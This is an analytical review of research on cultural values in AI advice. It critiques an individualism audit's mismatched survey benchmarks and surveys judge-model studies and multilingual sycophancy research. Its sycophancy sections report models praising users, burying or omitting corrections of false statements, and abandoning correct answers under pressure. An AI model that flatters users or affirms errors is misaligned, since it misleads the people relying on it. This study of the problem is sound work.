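Questionnaires have the same weakness with people in the countries these tests cover. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore and asked them about concrete situations. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted which values they put first in those situations, and the ranking could reverse between topics. For example, a man might put his family first when his father falls ill but himself first when he chooses a career.

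### An audit of ten dilemmas

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, April 2026) applied this approach to individualism. The audit uses ten dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student hates the degree that their parents borrowed money to pay for. In another, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In a third, an employee is certain that a manager's decision is wrong, but objecting openly seems disrespectful in their workplace.

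Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, answered under four conditions:

| Language of the prompt | Country stated? | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | United States only |
| Local language | No | Nine other countries |
| Local language | Yes | Nine other countries |
| English | Yes | Nine other countries |

Jeripity Venkata added a sentence such as "I am from India" to state the country. Ten dilemmas, three models and 28 combinations of country and condition gave 840 responses. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two judges' scores and subtracted a benchmark for the same country, taken from the World Values Survey. A positive gap was supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than the people it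 was for.

The gap averaged +0.76. It averaged +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, but −0.43 for Japan, the only country with a negative average. The gap was also negative for the dilemma about the manager, at −0.26. Jeripity Venkata concluded that models give Western, individualist advice almost everywhere, become more deferential at work, and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype.

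### What the benchmark measures

Each dilemma's benchmark is based on one of five survey questions, which the audit identifies by number. In the official World Values Survey questionnaire, four of these numbers belong to questions on other subjects.

| Question | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the official questionnaire | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event for work |
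| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Woman's career after marriage |

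IHSN's catalogue entry for the American data, *World Values Survey* (2024), also lists Q71 as confidence in the government. The survey's questions about obedience and divorce are Q17 and Q185.

The benchmark values suggest that Jeripity Venkata used data from the wrong questions, rather than using the right data and misprinting the question numbers. If Q45 measured acceptance of divorce, Germans would be slightly less accepting of it than Indians. If Q75 measured views on gender roles, Germans would be more traditional than Nigerians. Both results are hard to believe, but the same values would not be surprising if Q45 measured respect for authority and Q75 measured confidence in universities. So the audit probably compared advice about challenging a manager with how much people trust their government, even though someone can distrust the government and still never contradict their manager.

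Jeripity Venkata had GPT-4o independently match the ten dilemmas to the five subjects, and it agreed on seven. This checked only whether a subject such as "divorce" suited a dilemma about marriage, so it could not reveal that the data were about something else.

The benchmarks also have a problem of scale. Jeripity Venkata describes converting each national average so that the lowest possible answer becomes 1 and the highest becomes 5. Japan's benchmark for religion is 5.00, which would mean every Japanese respondent said religion was "not at all important". India's benchmark for Q75 is 1.00, which would mean every Indian respondent had a great deal of confidence in universities. A large national survey is unlikely to produce such unanimity. The values look more as if somebody had set the lowest national average in a larger group of countries to 1 and the highest to 5. In that case, Japan's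 5.00 means only that religion mattered less there than in the other countries. Subtracting it from a judge's score would not give a meaningful result, because the judge's score does not measure a country's position relative to others.

The audit also gives two values for India's Q75 benchmark, 2.08 in the text and 1.00 in the table. The 2.08 is the average of India's five benchmarks, so it is probably a mistake. Only 1.00 reproduces the published gap for India.

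The next table recalculates the gaps from the audit's own figures. Rounding can change the last digit.

| Country | Average advice score | Average benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
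| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but the gaps for Russia, China and Brazil are larger than India's. The gap for the United States is almost as large as India's, so even on these figures the models were not simply giving everyone the advice Americans would want.

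### Which findings survive

Neither the average gap of +0.76 nor Nigeria's +1.85 is valid, because both depend on benchmarks that mostly measure the wrong things on the wrong scale. The advice may well have been too individualist for many Nigerian users, but these figures can't show by how much. In a third of the cases, the prompt was also in English and named no country, so the models had no way to identify the user as Nigerian.

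The result for Japan doesn't hold up either. Advice to Japanese users scored 3.68, on the individualist side of the scale, and the gap is negative only because the benchmark is even higher. Four of the ten dilemmas have a Japanese benchmark of 5.00, two based on the question about religion and two on the question about respect for authority. Jeripity Venkata found that the gap grew to −0.48 without the three dilemmas about marriage and gender, but that calculation still included the two religion benchmarks. When the prompts were in English and stated the country, Japanese, Chinese and Mexican users all received advice averaging 3.50. Whether the advice is too collectivist for Japan depends on how collectivist the Japanese are, which psychologists dispute.

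The finding about managers still holds, but it is weaker. Adding the average benchmark back gives that dilemma an advice score of about 3.1, compared with 3.8 across all the dilemmas. The models were more cautious here than usual, but their advice was balanced rather than collectivist. Caution was sensible, since in the prompt, objecting openly could seriously damage the employee's career. The same calculation gives about 4.3 for the woman's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, so the advice on both was more individualist than average.

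The advice scores lean towards individualism in nearly every country, with India close to the middle. But the dilemmas were less even-handed than Jeripity Venkata intended. The student feels "suffocated", the wife does not want to give up her career, and the person with severe anxiety wants to follow a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist. A model that always sides with the user would therefore score as individualist. A fairer test would include a wife who wants to leave her job although her husband expects her to keep it.

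The two judges are another weak point, because their scores correlated at only 0.575 and so shared about a third of their variation. Averaging across many responses removes much of the random disagreement, but it can't remove a bias that both judges have. The judges' instructions defined only three points on the scale and did not include the dilemma. Jeripity Venkata did not compare the judges' scores with human ratings.

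The instructions also told the judges which country the user was from, which could have influenced their scores. The Nigerian responses allow a rough check, because the English prompts that didn't name a country were the same for Nigeria and the United States. The judges gave the American responses an average of 4.23 and the Nigerian ones 4.17, so knowing the country seems to have made little difference in this case.

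### Stating a country and changing the language

The comparisons between conditions are the audit's most useful results because they don't need a benchmark. When the English prompt said that the user was from Nigeria, the average fell from 4.17 to 3.78. Other countries' scores also changed, and the table shows four of them, which can be compared with the 4.23 for English prompts that didn't name a country.

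| Country | Local language only | Local language and country | English and country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

Switching to Hindi lowered the score by more than a point, while most other languages had much smaller effects. Saying that the user was Chinese had a larger effect than writing in Chinese. Saying in English that the user was from Germany made the advice slightly more individualist. The models therefore adapt their advice to the user's country, but the scores don't measure whether people there would find it better.

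Jeripity Venkata also compared the three models. With the country stated in both cases, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's individualism score by 0.144 and raised Gemini's by 0.139. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.094, which was not statistically significant. The effects are small and come from ten dilemmas, and the Claude and Gemini results would not remain significant under the correction for three comparisons that Jeripity Venkata used elsewhere. A larger test is needed to establish whether Claude and Gemini respond to language in opposite ways.

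Won and Hu (2026) test a related question on a larger scale in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*. They put 600 questions from an English-language advice forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 other languages, the models either answered a translated question in that language or answered in English "as a native speaker" of that language. In a separate task, each model chose whether the user should confront the problem directly, withdraw, or try something less direct, such as mediation or compromise.

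| Recommended action | English | Other language | English, as a native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Less direct approach | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Withdrawal | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

In this study, the language had a larger effect than the identity, whereas in the audit, stating a country usually had the larger effect. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because "I am from Korea" describes the person who needs advice, while "answer as a native Korean speaker" describes the adviser. Recommending confrontation also differs from recommending independence, since a woman can confront her brother about neglecting their parents.

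The native-speaker answers contained more warm and sociable words but gave less concrete help with what to say or do next. The difference remained when Won and Hu kept only the best translations and when they reworded the persona. A company that tests its chatbot by asking it in English to act Korean could therefore be misled about what the chatbot tells people who write in Korean. Won and Hu warn that the results do not show how real speakers of these languages would respond.

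Language can also affect the quality of advice. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small or medium-sized open models 20 advice questions in six languages, with no cultural cues in the questions. A model judge gave lower scores to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the judge was biased against a language, they had some answers translated. Answers written in English and translated into Hindi still scored higher than answers written in Hindi and translated into English. So when a model gives different advice in Hindi, what looks like adaptation to Indian culture may partly be a drop in quality.

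They also translated all the answers into English and asked the judge to assign each to one of six cultures. It usually chose the culture associated with the original language. A user who writes in Hindi without saying where she lives may therefore get advice that assumes an Indian setting, which could be unhelpful if she lives in Toronto.

### Choosing an answer or writing an essay

Rahman and Salam (2025) avoid scoring the advice on a single scale. In *CCD-Bench*, they had 17 models choose among ten answers to each of 2,182 dilemmas. Each answer represented one of the ten groups of countries in the GLOBE project, without naming it. All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Germanic Europe came second with 12.4 per cent and sub-Saharan Africa third with 11.5 per cent. The models chose the answers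 for Eastern Europe and for the Middle East and North Africa less than 6 per cent of the time each.

This supports the broad idea that models favour north-western European answers, but it doesn't fit a simple preference for individualism. The African answers did slightly better than those for English-speaking countries, at 11.3 per cent, and the value models cited most often in their reasons was loyalty to the in-group. An OpenAI model wrote all the answers from descriptions of the cultures. Human reviewers checked that they were reasonable, but the models may have preferred the Nordic ones because they sounded more helpful.

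Huang and colleagues found even less variety between models. Five American and five Chinese models chose each of Schwartz's values at almost the same rate as one another, with correlations of at least 0.99 between any two models. These correlations are based on overall totals, so two models could still disagree about many posts. But the result doesn't support the idea that a Chinese company's model will give advice that is more Chinese.

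*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents DOVE, a method that compares longer texts. The researchers collected 15,213 essays, blogs and other documents on 824 topics from South Korea, Japan, China and the United States, and had models write on the same topics. Other models then extracted the values in these texts and compiled them into a list, called a codebook. The procedure splits values that are too broad and merges those that overlap, for example combining "filial respect" and "filial piety" into "filial devotion".

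DOVE then measures how much the values in the models' texts would have to change to match those in the human ones. Its main term is:

**Cost = the sum, over all pairs of values i and j, of D(i, j) × π(i, j)**

Here π(i, j) is the amount of weight moved between two values, and D(i, j) is the distance between them, which is smaller if they have similar meanings or often appear together in the human texts. In an invented example, Korean writers give 60 per cent of the weight to filial devotion and 40 per cent to personal freedom, while a model does the reverse. Moving 20 per cent over a distance of 1 gives 0.20. If the model had put that 20 per cent on caring for relatives instead of freedom, the distance might be only 0.1 and the total 0.02. The full formula also lets some weight stay unmatched, but adds a penalty for it.

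Lee and colleagues tested DOVE on 12 models. When they steered a model towards one culture, its DOVE score for that culture rose by 5.6 per cent, while its score on World Values Survey questions rose by only 0.08 per cent. DOVE scores had an average correlation of 0.32 with how well models detected offensive content in different cultures, the highest of the six methods. The correlation was 0.24 for CDEval, the scenario test based on Hofstede's dimensions, and 0.16 for the survey questions. But with 12 models, a correlation of 0.32 could easily arise by chance, and detecting offensive content is quite different from giving advice.

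DOVE compares texts with texts, so it avoids the audit's worst problem, which is having to turn survey answers into advice scores. But people who publish essays and blogs may not be typical of their country. DOVE also doesn't score individualism, so it can show that a model's essays differ from Korean ones but not which are more individualist.

### Models as judges of cultural fit

Most of these studies use models to score or interpret the text, because having people in every country read thousands of answers would be slow and expensive. Whether this works depends on the kind of judgment required.

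Model judges do fairly well when they have something definite to check. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two model judges to decide whether an answer followed a documented norm, and people agreed with them about 86 per cent of the time. *CURE* (2025) gave a model judge a detailed scoring guide, and the judge's ratings had correlations of 0.72 to 0.81 with those of trained people.

Model judges do worse at assessing whether a text fits a culture. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares a model judge with one human rater on more than 1,200 answers. The two agreed closely on the quality of the language but poorly on the other three criteria, and on two of those the model's average score was about ten times the human's. *DIWALI* (2025) also reports that model judges, though small ones, were more generous than people about how well texts fitted Indian culture. Model judges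 may be mistaking fluent writing for cultural knowledge.

A model judge can also be reliable for one community but not for another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated AI-generated stories. Model judges' scores had correlations of 0.67 to 0.80 with the Hausa ratings but only around 0.3 with the AmaXhosa ratings, and none of the AmaXhosa correlations was statistically significant. Averaging the results across all five communities would hide this difference.

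*Jury Duty* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that "agreement with humans" doesn't specify which humans. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked 60 people in 12 countries whether a model's reply showed a particular fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. The majority answer was the same in every country for only one of 11 questions. Most raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria labelled some replies as stereotyping, while most raters elsewhere considered the same replies only partly stereotyping or not stereotyping at all. Each country had only five raters, so one person changing their mind could sometimes reverse a national majority, and the real differences may be smaller.

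Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge that Ayad and colleagues tested, scored 0.63 for agreement with these majorities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its agreement tended to be highest in countries where people agreed most with one another. A low score may therefore mean that the judge misunderstands a culture, or that people there disagree about the answer.

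## How models contradict users in different languages

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user when it should not. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for search terms about sunspots and mentions that their number peaks every hundred years, when it actually peaks about every eleven. The chatbot could tell her that a hundred is wrong, remark that many astronomers describe a shorter cycle, or call the topic fascinating and list the search terms. Only the last reply is clearly sycophantic. The remark about astronomers is indirect pushback, which disagrees by hinting or softening, and the student might not notice it.

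Whether a model disagrees is therefore separate from how it phrases the disagreement, but many tests give each reply a single score. Researchers also define sycophancy differently. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), some count agreement with false claims, while others count taking the user's side in a personal conflict, supporting the user's politics, or accepting the user's description of a situation. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face and counts indirectness as a sign of it. By that definition, a model that corrects people tactfully in Japanese could count as more sycophantic than one that corrects them bluntly in English, even if users learn from both that they were wrong.

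### Corrections that are easy to miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) separates the two matters by labelling phrases instead of whole replies. The researchers turned multiple-choice exam questions into false statements, 537 in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba). They gave these to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In the information-seeking prompts, the user assumed the statement was true and asked for something else. For example, a student asked for search terms, or a professor asked for academic papers. The researchers then looked for four types of phrase in the replies.

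| Type of phrase | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies to the information-seeking prompts. They mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4 per cent of all these replies, so nearly half of the replies that contradicted the user also affirmed the error in some way. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so most often, in 60.1 per cent of its replies. Most models tended to put the affirmation first. They also pushed back less against a statement from a textbook than against one from a friend, much as models gave more cautious advice about contradicting a manager.

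When the models contradicted users in Hindi, Chinese or Yoruba, they usually did so only indirectly. Four of the seven models also used explicit refutation less often in these three languages than in English. The researchers note that this fits the usual view that the three languages belong to high-context cultures, where speakers leave much unsaid, while English and German belong to low-context ones.

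Indirect pushback is the hardest of the four types to identify, however. Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with those of native speakers. Agreement ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect pushback and from 0.75 to 0.86 for explicit refutation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The native speakers of the other four languages started from the lead annotator's labels for an English translation, which probably raised their agreement. They could overrule these labels and sometimes did. For instance, neither German annotator accepted the German word for "practical" as praise.

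### Whether readers take the hint

The same researchers tested whether replies of this kind correct people's beliefs. They recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a model's reply to each, and rated the statement again. To hide the study's purpose, they told participants that the task was to pick the best search terms from each reply. Depending on the group, the replies contained explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or only affirmation.

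Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After replies with only indirect pushback, speakers of both languages rated the false statement inaccurate about 29 per cent of the time. Explicit refutation raised this to 47 per cent in English and 44 per cent in German, still less than half. Length may be part of the reason, since the models' replies to information-seeking prompts averaged nearly 47 lines, of which only two or three were pushback.

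Chinese speakers changed their minds significantly only after affirmation followed by indirect pushback. Indirect pushback without the affirmation did not work, so the result does not suggest that they are better at reading hints. Each combination of language and type of reply had only about 25 participants. The Chinese speakers also saw different statements from the others and were better educated on average, so the three languages are hard to compare.

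The researchers left out Hindi and Yoruba because models don't consistently write natural-sounding replies in them. So nobody has shown that Hindi speakers understand a model's hints as corrections, and if they don't, the hints fail as tactful corrections.

### Learned cultural norms

*Pushback in a Haystack* contains evidence against the idea that models correct people less directly in Hindi because they learned to write Hindi from people who hint. Five of the seven models gave more praise in Hindi than in any other language. Sociolinguists report that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South and East Asia, so a model that had picked up how Hindi speakers talk should have praised less in Hindi. The source of a statement also affected the models in similar ways across languages. If they had learned norms of deference, attributing a statement to a textbook or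 a professor might have reduced their corrections more in Hindi than in German.

A smaller test seems to give more support to the idea that culture affects how readily models contradict users. Beacon is an English test in which a model chooses between two prepared answers to a user's claim, one sycophantic and one not. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) gave 50 Beacon items to four small open models, in English and in Hindi adapted to Indian culture. The models chose the sycophantic answer 12 to 16 percentage points more often in the adapted Hindi. Sattigeri also gave one of the models, Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, a literal Hindi translation. It chose the sycophantic answer for none of the English items, one of the literally translated items and eight of the adapted items, so the adaptation appeared to matter far more than the language.

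But the rewriting changed little that was cultural. In the published examples, it mostly replaced an informal "I think" with a more formal "I believe", which also sounds more certain. Models tend to agree more with users who sound certain, according to other research cited in *Pushback in a Haystack*. Sattigeri did not test a more confident version in English, so the same change might have had the same effect in English. One published item was identical in both Hindi versions. In it, the user correctly thinks that India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic answer confirms it.

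Models may have learned opinions as well as manners from the text in each language. In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) took 353 opinions about abortion, feminism, atheism and climate change from tweets and asked three models from 2024 for their stance on each in six languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 10 per cent of the opinions in only one of the six languages, Gemini 1.5 Flash with 31 per cent and GPT-4o mini with 33 per cent. That language was usually Arabic for Claude and GPT, and most often Chinese for Gemini. The opinions that models agreed with only in Arabic were mainly against feminism and abortion, and those they agreed with only in Chinese also included some in favour of atheism.

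Aldahlawi and colleagues call this language-exclusive sycophancy, but every prompt attributed the opinion to "one of my friends". A model that agrees in Arabic that God forbids abortion may be repeating a view common in Arabic text rather than deferring to the user. A better test of sycophancy would check whether the model also agrees with a friend who holds the opposite view. Some of the differences between languages also don't look cultural. Gemini agreed with 43 per cent of the opinions in French and 2 per cent in Portuguese, which is hard to explain by the manners or beliefs of French and Portuguese speakers.

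Models associate norms with countries. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with the user's preference, such as whether to correct a coworker in public when local norms favour indirect feedback. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for changing the person's age and 0.7 per cent for gender. But a model that can apply a norm when the prompt mentions a country may not apply it when the only clue is that the user writes in Hindi.

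### Weak command of a language

A model may also agree with a false statement because it lacks the right answer in the user's language or can't write a good objection. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six open models in 38 languages, which they grouped by how much training text is available. Each item had a user's opinion and two prepared replies, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave the agreeing reply a higher probability than the other one.

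| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Almost none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Sarvam-M is the most informative case because it was built for Indian languages. Of the 14 languages in the middle group, 11 are South Asian, including Hindi, and Sarvam-M agreed with users less in this group than any other model did. If models agreed more in these languages because South Asian text is deferential, a model trained on more of that text should agree at least as much as the others. Sarvam-M's agreement rate rose sharply only in languages such as Khmer and Lao, in which it had little training.

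But the highest figures may reflect a weak grasp of the language rather than sycophancy. A model that can't read either reply would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and four of the six rates in the last column are fairly close to that. The agreeing replies can also repeat more of the user's words, which might lead a model that knows the language poorly to assign them a higher probability.

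Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Safer in Translation?*, translated 500 questions that contain a false assumption about cancer into five Indian languages. GPT-4o corrected 84.5 per cent of them in Hindi, against a published figure of 5.8 per cent in English. This is weak evidence that models correct people more in Hindi, because Palnitkar and colleagues did not run the English test themselves and warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Translation may also have weakened questions that were written to mislead models in English. The comparison between models is more useful. In Tamil, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 10 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o corrected 85.3 per cent. Tamil norms of politeness can't explain that improvement, so it must have come from changes in the models.

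*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) aims to separate sycophancy from weak knowledge. Pokharel and Agrawal first asked three models multiple-choice questions without pressure. They then challenged each answer, for example by saying that most people disagreed, but never suggested another one. They counted giving up a correct answer as true sycophancy and giving up a wrong one as uninformed deference. The table shows how often two of the models were right at first on questions about common misconceptions, and how often they then abandoned a correct answer.

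| Language | Qwen 2.5 7B: right at first | Qwen 2.5 7B: abandoned | GPT-5.4 mini: right at first | GPT-5.4 mini: abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 64% | 79% | 26% |
| Spanish | 65% | 30% | 77% | 19% |
| French | 61% | 46% | 80% | 24% |
| Russian | 63% | 39% | 73% | 16% |
| Chinese | 63% | 22% | 77% | 20% |
| Japanese | 60% | 10% | 76% | 23% |

Qwen changed its answers under challenge most in English, its best language, and least in Japanese, its worst. Readers might expect the opposite, because Qwen's knowledge is weaker in Japanese and Japanese speakers have a reputation for avoiding disagreement. Qwen may have understood the Japanese challenges less well and so had less reason to change its answers. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate and changed its answers less, with only small differences between languages.

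A correct first answer can also be a lucky guess. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 44 per cent right in Japanese on a second set of four-option questions. If it either had the answer or picked at random, about two in five of its correct answers were lucky, and abandoning a lucky answer is not really sycophancy. Pokharel and Agrawal also found that when a model abandoned a wrong answer, the new one was right 40 to 45 per cent of the time, so a test that counts every change as sycophancy overstates the problem.

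Weak command of a language can't explain all of the indirectness that *Pushback in a Haystack* found. Chinese has plenty of training text, but the models still only hinted at disagreement in it. Most models challenged false statements more often when the user asked directly whether they were true, so they often had the right answer and didn't give it. Starting a reply with "Wait a minute" also increased pushback, but it led to some objections to true statements.

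### Effects of training

Raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so training a model on people's ratings can teach it to agree with users. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the raters come mainly from English-speaking, individualist societies and may find advice more helpful when it favours autonomy. This is plausible, but the audit did not test it.

If most of the ratings are for English replies, a model might learn to please users most strongly in English, which would fit Qwen's results. But developers also train models not to be sycophantic, and if they do this mainly in English, models should be least sycophantic in English. That would fit Claude 3.5 Haiku, which agreed with 3 per cent of the opinions about abortion and similar topics in English and 21 per cent in Arabic. Since training mainly in English could lead to either result, it explains little about a particular model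 unless we know what that model's training contained.

Training on ratings is probably not the only cause of the habit. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) finds that models receiving messages from other models conform to a wrong consensus even before any training on ratings. A single message arguing for the right answer reduced conformity under more kinds of pressure than warnings in the prompt did, which resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments. However, conformity to other models may work differently from deference to a user.

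Models differ widely even within one language, which is the strongest sign that training matters. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, gave three Chinese companies' models 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on real Chinese searches. When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek, answering without a reasoning step, changed 12.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones and 18.4 per cent to "uncertain", the highest rates in the study. Telling the models to judge the facts independently raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points but did not raise DeepSeek's or Doubao's. All three models answered in Chinese, so Chinese speakers' norms can't account for these differences.

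Liu and colleagues mention that retreating to "uncertain" may resemble hedging to save the user's face. But all three models retreated less often when they reasoned before answering. That fits a lack of confidence in the answer better than politeness, since thinking harder about the facts gives no reason to be less polite. The test had no English version, so it can't show whether the retreats are particular to Chinese.

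The best-supported explanation for why small models agree more with users in languages with little training text is that the models have a weak command of those languages. This doesn't explain the hints in Chinese. Cultural norms could explain them, but the praise in Hindi is evidence against that explanation. Differences in training probably account for much of the variation between models.

### An experiment to separate them

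None of these studies recorded how native speakers would correct the same errors, which a better experiment should do first. Researchers could ask a few hundred speakers of each language to answer the student who is wrong about sunspots, then label the phrases in their replies the way *Pushback in a Haystack* labeled those in models' replies. This would show whether Hindi speakers really hint more than English speakers when a stranger gets a fact wrong.

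The researchers would then give the same errors to a model, but keep only those it reliably identifies when asked directly in that language. Repeating each question with the answer options in a different order would remove most lucky guesses. They would vary the user's country separately from the language, for instance with a user in Delhi writing in English and one who grew up in Toronto writing in Hindi. The user would sound equally confident in every version. They would also run the test on the same model before and after training on ratings, and on copies trained on ratings from people in different countries.

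The table shows what each explanation predicts about the gap in directness between Hindi and English replies.

| Explanation | With only errors the model can identify | When a user in Delhi writes in English | Before training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural norms | The gap remains and resembles the one between native speakers | Replies become less direct | The gap already exists |
| Weak command of Hindi | The gap mostly disappears | Nothing changes | The gap already exists |
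| Training on ratings | The gap remains and follows the raters' preferences | Depends on what the raters rewarded | The gap is small or absent |

Training copies of a leading model with different raters would be expensive, but a small open model would do for a first test. A model that has had only its initial training doesn't answer like a chatbot, so the researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to a blunt correction and a hint.

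More than one explanation could be true, and they might have opposite effects. A model has to write Hindi well before it can hint the way Hindi speakers do, so better Hindi could make it more indirect but also less likely to accept a false statement. To detect both effects, researchers would need to test several models of increasing ability in Hindi and measure how often each one disagrees separately from how bluntly it does so.

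## Whether matching a country's average makes behaviour appropriate

If such an experiment found that most Hindi speakers hint at a stranger's mistakes, a developer might conclude that a chatbot should hint in Hindi too. But the finding describes what people do, and the conclusion is about what a machine ought to do. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, complained that writers slip from the first kind of claim to the second without explaining how. Spelled out, the developer's argument needs four premises:

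1. Most people in this country value X.
2. This user comes from there, so she probably values X as well.
3. People who value X in their dealings with one another also want it from a machine.
4. A chatbot should treat its users the way they want.

Together, these claims support the conclusion that the chatbot should act on X with this user. A developer could check the first three because they are factual, but the fourth is a moral claim, which no survey can establish.

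### Reasons to match

One reason to match a country's average behaviour is respect for its customs. A guest takes off his shoes at the door without asking the host to justify the custom. A chatbot's message to an elderly Korean woman is rude if it uses the style that Koreans use with close friends, whatever its developer intended.

Matching a country's average can also make advice more useful. For a man who wants to leave the family business, the hardest part is telling his parents, and a reply that only encourages him to follow his dreams doesn't help him plan for that.

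The third reason is that no chatbot is culturally neutral. A chatbot that makes no adjustments for culture still has manners and priorities, and most of the tests described earlier found that these lean towards the United States or north-western Europe. More than a billion people use chatbots, mostly from a few companies, so even a slight lean could affect many societies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites the argument that developers present their own values as universal and so impose them on everyone else.

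These are good reasons not to treat American habits as the default, but weaker reasons for using a national average. The guest at the door can learn much more about what to do from the other shoes in the hall than from the country's individualism score.

### From the average to the user

Something can be common in a country without people there considering it part of their culture. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, give the example that Portuguese people mostly live in buildings of three to seven floors. They think tests based on Hofstede's dimensions or the World Values Survey have a related problem, because survey answers vary with education and class, while much of what a group regards as its own culture does not. For example, people in Portugal love fado music whether or not they went to university.

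The second premise is also doubtful, because people within a country differ so much. The chatbot often has to guess the country too, since, as Branco and colleagues note, people don't begin their questions with "in Spain". A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. When people do mention where they are from, it may be because local custom is their problem. A woman who writes that she comes from a traditional family in Jaipur might be asking how to get out of an arranged marriage, and a chatbot that took this as a request for traditional advice would misunderstand her.

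Even accurate matching can serve people badly. In a hypothetical country, 60 per cent of users prefer hints and 40 per cent prefer plain correction. A chatbot that always hints suits 60 per cent of them. A developer who wanted to represent everyone might instead make it choose at random, hinting 60 per cent of the time and correcting plainly 40 per cent of the time, so that its replies matched the national distribution. This chatbot would get a perfect score on a test that compared distributions, but it would suit only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of users.

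A model that matches a country's average fails the same minority every time, and those people may have more at stake than the majority. Where most people disapprove of homosexuality, a gay teenager who asks whether something is wrong with him needs an answer that does not depend on their opinion.

### Order, freedom and "Asian values"

Political leaders had a similar argument about whole countries in the 1990s, when several Asian governments objected to Western pressure on democracy and individual rights. Lee Kuan Yew, who had been prime minister of Singapore for three decades, gave the best-known version of their case in a 1994 interview with *Foreign Affairs*. He said Eastern societies see the individual as part of a family, and the family as part of a wider society. Their main aim, in his view, is a well-ordered society in which everyone can enjoy their freedom. He thought the United States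 had let individuals behave as they pleased at the expense of order, and pointed to its guns, drugs and violent crime.

Lee claimed that people in East Asia value order more than Americans do, and that freedom depends on order. Much of his argument relies on the second claim, which is not about Asian culture and, if true, is as true in Chicago as in Singapore.

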